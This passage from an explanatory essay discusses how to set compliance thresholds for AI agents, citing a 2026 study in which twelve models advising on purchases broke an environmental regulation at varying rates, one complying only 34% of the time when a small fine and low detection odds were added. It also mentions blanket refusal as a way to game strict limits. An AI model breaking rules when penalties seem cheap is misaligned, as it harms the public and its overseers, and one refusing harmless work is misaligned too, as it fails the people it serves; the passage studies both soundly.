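*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) judged 12 models by their compliance with a rule rather than against a human rate. Each model advised a company on purchases under an environmental regulation, and it complied if it chose a certified supplier over cheaper ones. The models' overall compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5%, so none would have met a 95% minimum.

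The limit has to come with a description of the test. Ten of the 12 models complied every time when the regulation was worded as a requirement and the prompt mentioned no fine. Gemini 3 Flash would have passed that version but failed badly when the prompt added a small fine and a low chance of being caught, since it then complied only 34% of the time.

The main objection to a fixed limit is that someone has to choose it, and a strict limit can do harm. If the limit is 1%, a model that obeys 5% of harmful orders fails, even if the people it would replace obey 30%. Strict limits also reward refusal. A model that refused every request would meet any limit but be useless, so the researcher should also measure how often it carries out harmless instructions, as Köbis and colleagues did with honest instructions.

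For severe harm, a fixed limit is still the best of these standards because it is the only one based on how much harm a failure would do. Testing a matched group of people can show whether keeping people in the job would be safer. If the model exceeds the limit but obeys much less often than those people, the developer has a reason to add safeguards to the job itself, such as a second approval from someone who is not using the same model.
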